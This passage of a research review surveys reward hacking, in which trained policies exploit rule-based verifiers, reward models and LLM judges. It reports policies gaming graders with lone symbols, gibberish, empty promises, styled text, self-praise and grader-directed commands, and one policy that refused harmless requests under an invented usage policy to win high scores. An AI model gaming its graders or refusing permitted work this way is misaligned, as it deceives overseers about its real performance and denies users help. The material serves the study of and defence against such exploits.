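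When the three rule-based verifiers marked an answer correct, they were right at least 98% of the time. But they rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form. They accepted between 78% and 88% of correct answers on one hard set of mathematics problems, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. The team therefore used a hybrid, in which a language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. This recovers correct answers, but it also means that an empty or meaningless answer can still be accepted after the rules have rejected it.

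The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against several verifiers and measured its average score on six mathematics benchmarks. It scored 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with a hybrid of rules and an off-the-shelf generative model of 1.5 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 grading examples. On answers that the rules reject, its precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%.

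Training with the more accurate verifier produced a worse policy. The policy's best checkpoint scored only 55.6, and after about 450 training steps its reward surged while its grades from GPT-4o, the gold grader, fell steeply. The policy had learned to write either a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In one logged case, the verifier's reasoning treated a lone symbol as notation around the correct value and marked the two as equal. Training on a second mathematics set and on general science also ended in reward hacking. In the science run, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, down from 36.4% before training. None of these runs had a KL penalty, which may be why the policy could write long gibberish without losing reward.

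To see how widespread the weakness was, the team wrote 13 types of worthless answers and tried them on 471 problems. The types include single symbols, gibberish, bare verdicts, claims of authority, unsupported assurances that the answer is correct, and commands to the grader. The commands overlap with prompt injection.

| Verifier | Kind | Average success of the 13 families | Most successful family |
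|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Generative | 23.7% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B verifier | Generative | 18.8% | 35.0% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | Generative | 12.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Generative | 12.0% | 37.8% |
| General-Verifier | Generative | 7.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| xVerify-3B | Discriminative | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Discriminative | 0.1% | 0.4% |

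Nearly every exploit failed against the discriminative verifiers, despite their small size. The larger one also stayed reliable in training. Over 550 steps, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the policy's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 6.9% to 21.7%.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A misleading answer can steer the reasoning that a generative verifier writes, whereas a discriminative verifier writes no reasoning. Training a model simply to choose between correct and incorrect may also teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

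The results from Zhao and colleagues fit the second explanation better. Their general-purpose judges also replied yes or no without reasoning, and several accepted near-empty answers most of the time. Multi-sub RM replied in the same way, but its developers had trained it on 160,000 labelled verdicts, and it accepted only 1.1% of them. So a lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain the failures, and the training probably matters more. But both discriminative verifiers in the comparison come from one project, so something else about their training could be responsible.

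The two studies report very different results for Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted 66.8% of near-empty texts in Zhao and colleagues' study and 1.2% of worthless answers in Huang and colleagues'. The choice of texts can't explain the gap, because both studies tried lone symbols on mathematics problems, and the acceptance rates were 46% to 91% in the first and 0.4% in the second. The most likely cause is the prompt. Huang and colleagues left the question out when they used general models as verifiers, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving it out nearly eliminated false positives on mathematics. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge and its prompt together, so a developer who rewords the prompt can't rely on the old rate.

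It is also unclear how much of the small verifier's added fragility came from fine-tuning, because Huang and colleagues included the question in the prompt for trained verifiers but not for the untrained version. The discriminative verifiers' resistance is more impressive because they saw the question too.

### Rewording that should change nothing

Reward models can also misjudge sensible answers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models still preferred the better answer after changes to the text that shouldn't matter. They applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Some add quotation marks or meaningless strings, some imitate natural noise such as typos and paraphrases, and others target code, mathematics or safety. Most changes apply to both answers, so the ranking should stay the same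 even if the writing gets worse.

The team tested ten of the top-ranked reward models, with roughly 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Seven gave scores, and three were language models that compared the two answers. Large and small models of both types lost accuracy, and some changes pushed it below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven scoring models, the one that was originally most accurate lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. RewardBench therefore overstated how good these models were and may have ranked them in the wrong order.

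In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution presents its final result in one format and every incorrect solution in another. When researchers swapped the two formats, reward model accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Some of the original accuracy had evidently come from recognising the format, which a policy could copy without solving the problem.

Averaged over all the changes, the score of a reward model that the team trained in the standard way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary conversations and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered each score by only about 5 points.

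These failures show that wording affects the score, so a policy could gain reward by rewording its answers. Some changes shifted scores considerably without altering the ranking, so the accuracy figures understate the effect of wording. The failures aren't exploits in themselves, because a wrong ranking doesn't mean that a bad answer got a high score.

These results call for some caution because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the team checked only a small number by hand, so some may have changed the meaning. A few of the other changes are openly adversarial, such as adding comments to good code that call it bad. A reward model that lowers its score in response has arguably been misled by evidence that a hurried human reviewer might also believe.

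### Fluent answers with surface appeal

Exploits that produce fluent answers are harder to recognise than those that produce gibberish or empty ones, because a fluent answer may deserve some of its score. They are clearest when the answer is wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a reward model used to pick the best of many answers. It ranked a detailed, step-by-step answer that was wrong and ignored the required format above a short, correct answer that followed it. The problem may grow with the number of answers, because a larger sample is more likely to include an elaborate answer.

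Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, tried to isolate the effect of style by keeping the content fixed. They had a language model restyle answers from GPT-4.1-mini with eight kinds of edit, such as changes to length or tone. A program learned from the judge's scores which edits to try next and kept the best versions, with a couple of dozen tries per answer. On a nine-point scale, the average gain ranged from 1.3 points with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge to 2.0 with a large Qwen3 model, with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3-mini in between.

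All five judges tended to reward longer answers and more italics, but they differed on other features. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 rewarded special characters, for instance, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them.

The team also tried the method on an automated reviewer of research papers. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer, the average rating rose from 5.7 to 7.6, but it still reached 7.3 when the edits were chosen at random. Learning which edits the judge favored therefore added little here, and most of the gain came from trying many edits and keeping the best. With o3-mini as the reviewer, the rating rose only from 7.4 to 7.7.

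The gains probably overstate how far style alone misleads these judges. If scores vary at random, keeping the best of many tries raises the result even when no edit helps. Some edits may also have made the answers clearer, which would justify a higher score. The main check that the edits preserved the content was a language model's similarity rating, which was above 90% for most answers but still leaves room for a longer answer to include something useful. Still, the judges also raised their scores on factual questions, where presentation should matter least.

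### What tests on a fixed grader can show

A successful test proves that an exploit exists, and it takes far less compute than a training run. A failed test is much weaker evidence that no exploit exists. In the gibberish experiment, none of 800 random texts got a high score from the Llama-based reward model, but a search then found gibberish that outscored GPT-5 every time. Likewise, a grader that rejects known exploits may accept others that nobody has tried.

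Developers also can't tell from tests of this kind whether a policy will find an exploit. Huang and colleagues tested a small verifier on lone symbols and gibberish, the two kinds of text that the policy learned to write. Before fine-tuning, the verifier accepted 23.6% of lone symbols and 20.8% of gibberish. Afterwards, it accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. These rates don't clearly favour either version, yet only the fine-tuned one suffered reward hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original version. If so, that version's good record in training is little evidence of how it would fare against a stronger policy.

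Some of the figures are out of date. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the team reduced false positives to nearly zero by training judges on examples of empty openers. Newer general models seem to have improved without such training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen judges from 2026 on 14 known exploits. One judge accepted essentially only one of the texts, and the other accepted each text on at most 1.5% of problems. The high rates for near-empty answers are therefore best read as describing older judges. The *reWordBench* figures also describe reward models from early 2025 or before. Developers have since trained others to withstand rewording, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) compares them on the same benchmark.

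The results on gibberish and style are harder to dismiss as outdated. The gibberish worked on a reward model that led a recent benchmark. It came from a search against that particular model, so resistance to published exploits wouldn't necessarily have helped. The preference for length appeared in all five judges that Yang and colleagues tested, several years after researchers first saw it in reward models.

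## Which exploits does a model find by itself during training?

A policy can learn an exploit without anyone attacking the grader. The policy's answers vary randomly, so one occasionally contains something the grader overrates. Training then makes similar answers more likely, and the policy receives more and more undeserved reward. In the failed run that Zhao and colleagues investigated, the policy came to write mostly near-empty answers in this way. A flaw in the grader does no harm in training if the policy never writes the text that triggers it.

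### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

Many grading errors give a policy nothing to exploit. In their review, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. Random errors mostly just slow learning. Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, whatever they look like. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the correct answer's average lead is

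$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO compares answers only within a group, so learning depends on $J$, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, $J$ is 0.7, and the policy still learns to solve the problems, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is zero, the rewards don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

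Policies can withstand a lot of this noise. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed. In a study that used a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, random errors lowered scores by up to 31 points.

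The formula doesn't explain every result. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its score on the same test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. The model may have memorised part of the test, since it could complete more than half of the problems after seeing only the first 60% of each.

Systematic errors can do much more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added one type of error at a time to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers, and trained policies with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the policy learned to avoid the format. When the checker rejected correct answers in English,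 the policy switched to Chinese.

Checkers that accepted wrong answers had more lasting effects. In one run the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then got the same reward, so the policy stopped improving. In other runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opener, the policy added it to otherwise ordinary solutions, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a perfect checker. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy wrote imitation code with made-up output, which led to wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

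The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. Errors spread unevenly around the correct answer could also cause a collapse, while evenly spread errors caused only a plateau, even at a higher error rate. The loss of accuracy depended on how often the starting policy used the trigger and how large an advantage it gave. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

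Policies also fail to learn to exploit some systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming problems whose tests let some incorrect programs through. These tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged, and the false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently found no general way to write incorrect programs that pass the tests.

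These conclusions come from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

To predict which exploit a policy will learn first, Lyu and colleagues combine the judge's false-positive rate with the policy's propensity, which is how often it writes the exploit before training rewards it. They call the result exposure. For a policy that writes $N$ answers per training step,

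$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

At the start of training, the expected number of times an exploit is rewarded per step depends on how often the policy produces it and how often it gets past the judge. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. An exploit that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 times. One that appears in 1% and gets past the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 2.3 times. The judge is more vulnerable to the second exploit, but training should reinforce the first sooner because it is rewarded more often.

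The team tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small policy trained with GRPO on math problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 families of known exploits, including lone symbols, gibberish, formulaic openers and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. The policy wrote one of these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so even a judge that accepted every exploit would have produced an exposure below 0.03.

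They therefore planted the exploits in a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and the team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every family had each share once. With the same judge, the false-positive rates stayed the same across versions while the propensities changed, so the team could tell whether propensity itself affects the outcome.

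Before each run, the team measured how often the judge accepted each exploit on 471 problems and how often the policy wrote it, and recorded the predictions. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 answers, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The team counted an exploit as having taken hold once the share of evaluation answers that used it successfully had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

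Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges between them. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12.

| Score | Runs in which it ranked the first exploit highest (of 12) | AUROC in 24 of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |

The last column gives the AUROC, which measures how well each score separates the exploits that took hold from those that didn't (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure. Testing the judge alone is therefore a good way to find out which exploits are dangerous, but it predicts poorly which will come first. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was not a useful warning sign, with an AUROC of 0.379.

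Planting 14 exploits at once replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is unrealistic. In six further runs, the team planted only two exploits at a time, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure predicted that one exploit would come first and either the false-positive rate or the propensity predicted the other. In one pair, a false claim of authority appeared in about 2.1% of answers and passed 61% of the time, while an empty assurance of correctness appeared in about 0.5% and passed 90% of the time. The claim of authority came first in both runs with this pair. Across all six runs, the exploit that exposure predicted came first.

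Exposure also roughly predicted when an exploit would take hold. An exploit with twice the exposure took about half as many steps. The curve the team fitted to the main runs predicts about step 90 for an exposure of 3.1 and step 120 for 2.3. In the six runs with two planted exploits, the first took hold about a third sooner than predicted, but always within the range the team had recorded in advance.

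The experiment also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and a formulaic opener on 61%, while the original verifier accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one. The earlier tests had missed most of this difference because they averaged over several texts in each family, and a judge's acceptance rate for a single text can differ from the family average by up to 67 percentage points. The difference between the verifiers could explain Huang and colleagues' result even if their policy was strong enough to exploit both.

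### Why exploits took hold only on hard problems

Exploits took hold in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. None took hold on easy problems, which the original policy solved five to seven times in eight, even though the judges accepted the exploits equally often on both.

The likely reason is the way GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group. The average reward is then $q$, and the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven rather than eight, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted answer scores $1-q$ above the average, so its advantage is

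$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets only about 0.5. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted around 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

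A rejected answer gets a negative advantage, so on average training reinforces an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time, training reinforces it on hard problems, where the judge accepts 20% of the other answers, but discourages it on easy problems, where the judge accepts 64% of them. Adjusting exposure for this effect raised its AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993.

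The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The gap in advantage remained among problems from a single source, but the team didn't train policies on one source alone.

### After the first exploit

Blocking one exploit may only lead the model to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a single exploit, as a developer might do after discovering it. In two of these runs, they blocked the exploit that had originally taken over first. A different exploit took over instead, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In the remaining two runs, they blocked the exploit with the highest false-positive rate, and the same exploit came first as before.

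Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time and ordinary answers 26% of the time, so the exploit brought almost no advantage and never became common.

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens once training has changed the policy. In six runs, a second exploit later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once one exploit makes up most of a group, the average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. Only an exploit that the judge accepts more often can then become more common, and only if the policy still writes it sometimes. In one run, the exploit with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the policy's answers, and the first exploit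 remained the most common.

The study's main weakness is that it used a single small policy and planted all the exploits. The three control runs without planted exploits showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results therefore show which exploit prevails when several are available, but not how often a policy finds one by itself. A larger policy might also find exploits outside the 14 known families. The choice of judge also matters, since no exploit's exposure would have reached 0.17 with the more resistant of the two Qwen judges from 2026. The team didn't train a policy against that judge for this reason.

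Other policies, including the one Huang and colleagues trained, have found exploits without planted examples. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers and within about 170 steps. Whether a policy finds an exploit during training can therefore depend partly on chance.

Developers can also introduce examples of reward hacking by accident when they fine-tune a policy on another model's answers. In another study in the review, 1.2% of such answers hacked the reward by tampering with the tests that checked the model's work. Two of the six models fine-tuned on these answers began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without this fine-tuning also learned to hack, but their performance only levelled off.

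### High scores for reasoning that doesn't solve the problem

If a policy has almost no chance of solving a problem, nearly all of the reward it can gain comes from the grader's mistakes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Reward Under Attack* by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They tracked the accuracy of the final answers separately.

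A policy trained against a Skywork reward model, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, raised its average reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. It had learned to write elaborate solutions that looked like competent mathematics. A policy trained against a Qwen reward model, which checks for the first wrong step, reached the maximum reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps while its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with a single sentence saying that it would work through the problem. The grader found no wrong step because the sentence makes no mathematical claim.

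To measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the team had GPT-4o reword solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions had an average reward of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641, but the trained policy's average fell to 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% probably doesn't reflect better reasoning, since accuracy had hardly improved. The Skywork model may have been rewarding the appearance of mathematical progress, which remains when the wording changes.

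Tests that involved no training had given little sign of either failure. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only about 0.02 on average, which suggested that style hardly mattered. The team had also searched for token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked well against the small Skywork model but failed against the Qwen model, which later gave its maximum score to a response that promised a solution without giving one. The search had added text to existing solutions, whereas the policy could leave the solution out altogether.

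### Biases that a policy discovers early or late

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting and when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem with CHERRL, a test environment with a known bias. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second checks for a chosen feature, which earns the answer a bonus of 0.5. Since the environment records the rubric score and the bonus separately, researchers can see when the policy starts to gain from the bonus instead of from better answers.

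The team trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, with four biases for each. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm or reassuring phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
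| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A set three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half the odds of finding it in a bad one. Features with low ratios took much longer to spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that if a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so its bonus had to outweigh their lower scores.

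Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, and the features may also have differed in how often the policy used them at the start. The policy never exploited two of the biases, warm phrases in the instruction task and the three-part format in the health task, and the team's explanation is that these features were rare. That fits the idea of exposure, because a bonus has no effect on a policy that never earns it.

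After a policy discovers a bias, how quickly it exploits it seems to depend on how easily it can produce the feature. In most runs, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. But the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the other three at least 95% of the time but the format only 66% of the time.

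Exploitation reduced the benefit of training but didn't always eliminate it. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bias. It scored 44.4 with the bonus for particular words and 43.2 with the bonus for warm phrases, both slightly above its starting score, but fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. On the instruction-following benchmark, all three biased runs ended below the starting score.

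A policy can also exploit a rubric without fooling the judge that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a policy on medical questions with a strong judge, then asked a panel of leading models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The policy had improved on what the rubric measured while getting worse in ways it didn't cover. A more accurate judge wouldn't correct this. However, the comparison without the rubric depends on the preferences of language models, and doctors might have chosen differently.

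### When a model judges its own answers

Some developers train models on their own judgments, without reference answers. The model writes several answers to a question, judges which are correct, and learns to prefer the ones it accepted. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on grade-school arithmetic with Qwen3-4B. Zhou told the model to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou then checked the final answers against a key the model never saw.

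During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The original judge, which Zhou kept unchanged for comparison, accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. These answers were neatly laid out and shorter than the earlier false positives, but their arithmetic was wrong. A control run that used the same training method, but with the answer key in place of the judge, raised accuracy by about 3 points and didn't inflate the judge's acceptance rate, so training on the judge's verdicts probably caused the rise in accepted wrong answers.

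The size of such a gap has a simple limit. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $\text{FPR}$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $\text{FNR}$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \le 1-a$$

A model that is right 20% of the time can therefore have a gap of at most 80 percentage points, and Zhou observed about 74. When the models could reason before answering, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The large gap depends on the artificially low accuracy, but a model could have similarly low accuracy on problems near the limit of its ability. On programming problems, where Qwen3-1.7B could reason freely and wrote correct code about 30% of the time, the gap was already 28 points before any training.

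Zhou repeated the arithmetic experiment with Gemma 3 12B and five random seeds. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of the runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

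## Do exploits found on one grader fool others?

Some exploits found on one grader also fool other graders, including more capable ones, while some work only on the original. Developers often check a training run with a second grader, but if an exploit transfers to it, both graders' scores rise and the run looks successful.

### An exploit that also fooled stronger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of transfer in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold grader, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score directly. Others, the reasoning judges, first learned to imitate the gold grader's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement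 learning that rewarded them for coming close to the gold score. The team trained small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, without a KL penalty, and had the gold grader score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges behaved like those in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. Most eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, but what they had learned didn't fool the gold grader, and their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

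Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also got nearly perfect scores from their own judges, but this time the gold scores rose too, which such experiments usually count as success. The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The team then inspected 100 answers from the policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. It consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and claimed that a usage policy forbade them. It then made up a usage policy to fit the request and added an assessment that praised its own refusal. In one published example, the gold grader treated the invented usage policy as real in its reasoning and gave the answer a 9.

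Rewriting the gold grader's instructions didn't help it detect the exploit. The original instructions already included a rule against answers designed to inflate the score, because the team had seen such answers in preliminary runs. In the rewrites, the team changed the format, content and structure of the instructions, targeted this particular exploit, and added rules to the system prompt, which the grader, gpt-oss-120b, was trained to prioritise over other text.

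The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The benchmark's prompts differ from those used in training, and its judge picks a winner instead of giving a score. The team also trained a second Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
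| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained against a comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained against a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 79.8% | 81.2% |

The first policy's exploit transferred well to creative writing and less well to hard prompts. The second policy came close to o3 on both. Its answers restated the user's request with extra requirements that the answers already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the competing answer for missing them.

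The result may depend on the starting policy, since policies built on Qwen models did worse on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 and the gold grader come from the same company and may share training data, so judges from other developers might have been harder to fool.

### The role of the gold grader's reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judges, which gives some idea of why the exploit also worked on the gold grader. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

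| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold grader | Did high scores carry over to the gold grader? |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, imitated the gold grader's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, imitated the gold grader's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 4B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
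| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold grader | 89.7 | No |

A judge's agreement with the gold grader on ordinary answers doesn't predict whether exploits found on that judge will also fool the gold grader. Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement fooled only that judge, while policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the gold grader's reasoning fooled both that judge and the gold grader. In these experiments, distilling the reasoning (training the small model on the larger one's reasoning) seems to have been necessary for exploits to transfer.

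It wasn't sufficient, however, because a distilled judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained policies whose gold scores eventually fell. Shorter reasoning also generally led to lower gold scores. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average, while the versions distilled from shorter reasoning wrote about 200 or 43.

Exploits may transfer because a judge that copies the gold grader's reasoning also copies its mistakes. A model trained against the small judge would then find weaknesses that the large one shares. In the published example, the gold grader's reasoning moves from whether the request is allowed to whether the refusal is appropriate, and an invented policy corrupts that step. But this can't fully explain the transfer, because the small judges didn't learn from GPT-4.1.

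### Exploits that other graders rejected

Exploits transferred less between graders in the rubric experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

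With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. So the panel eventually rejected most of what the policy gained from the weak judge. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, are consistent with the panel's judgments. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

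The two training judges nevertheless made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion (36% of the rejected cases), credited content that the answer never stated (35%), or accepted a related but different claim (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. An exploit of a weak judge may therefore also work on a stronger one, but less often. The experiment counted only credit that every panel member rejected, so it can't measure how many exploits also fooled the panel.

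In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b was a fairly reliable judge, yet Liu and colleagues' policies fooled it thoroughly. The rubrics may explain the difference. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer had to contain, and a refusal contains few of them. A judge that gives one overall score can more easily accept a refusal as the right answer. This explanation is only a guess, because the starting policies also differed.

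*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) measured transfer rates directly, using four kinds of text written to dictate the judge's verdict. The judges were three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and two frontier models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. An attempt counted as a success if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The ranges below cover the four kinds of text.

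| Target | Texts taken from open judges | Texts taken from frontier judges | Texts aimed at the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open judges | 50.5–62.6% | 38.6–52.1% | 50.6–68.1% |
| Frontier judges | 22.4–35.2% | 20.8–31.8% | 27.0–44.3% |

Texts developed against open judges worked about half as often on frontier judges as on other open judges. Most of this difference comes from frontier judges' general resistance rather than a failure to transfer, since they also resisted texts aimed directly at them. Tailoring a text to its target helped somewhat. Texts refined by an automated search, the most successful kind, worked on frontier judges 44% of the time when developed against them and 35% when developed against an open judge.

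These rates are a rough guide at best, because the frontier judges are several generations old and the texts came from people and a search program rather than from a policy in training.

### Features that many judges reward

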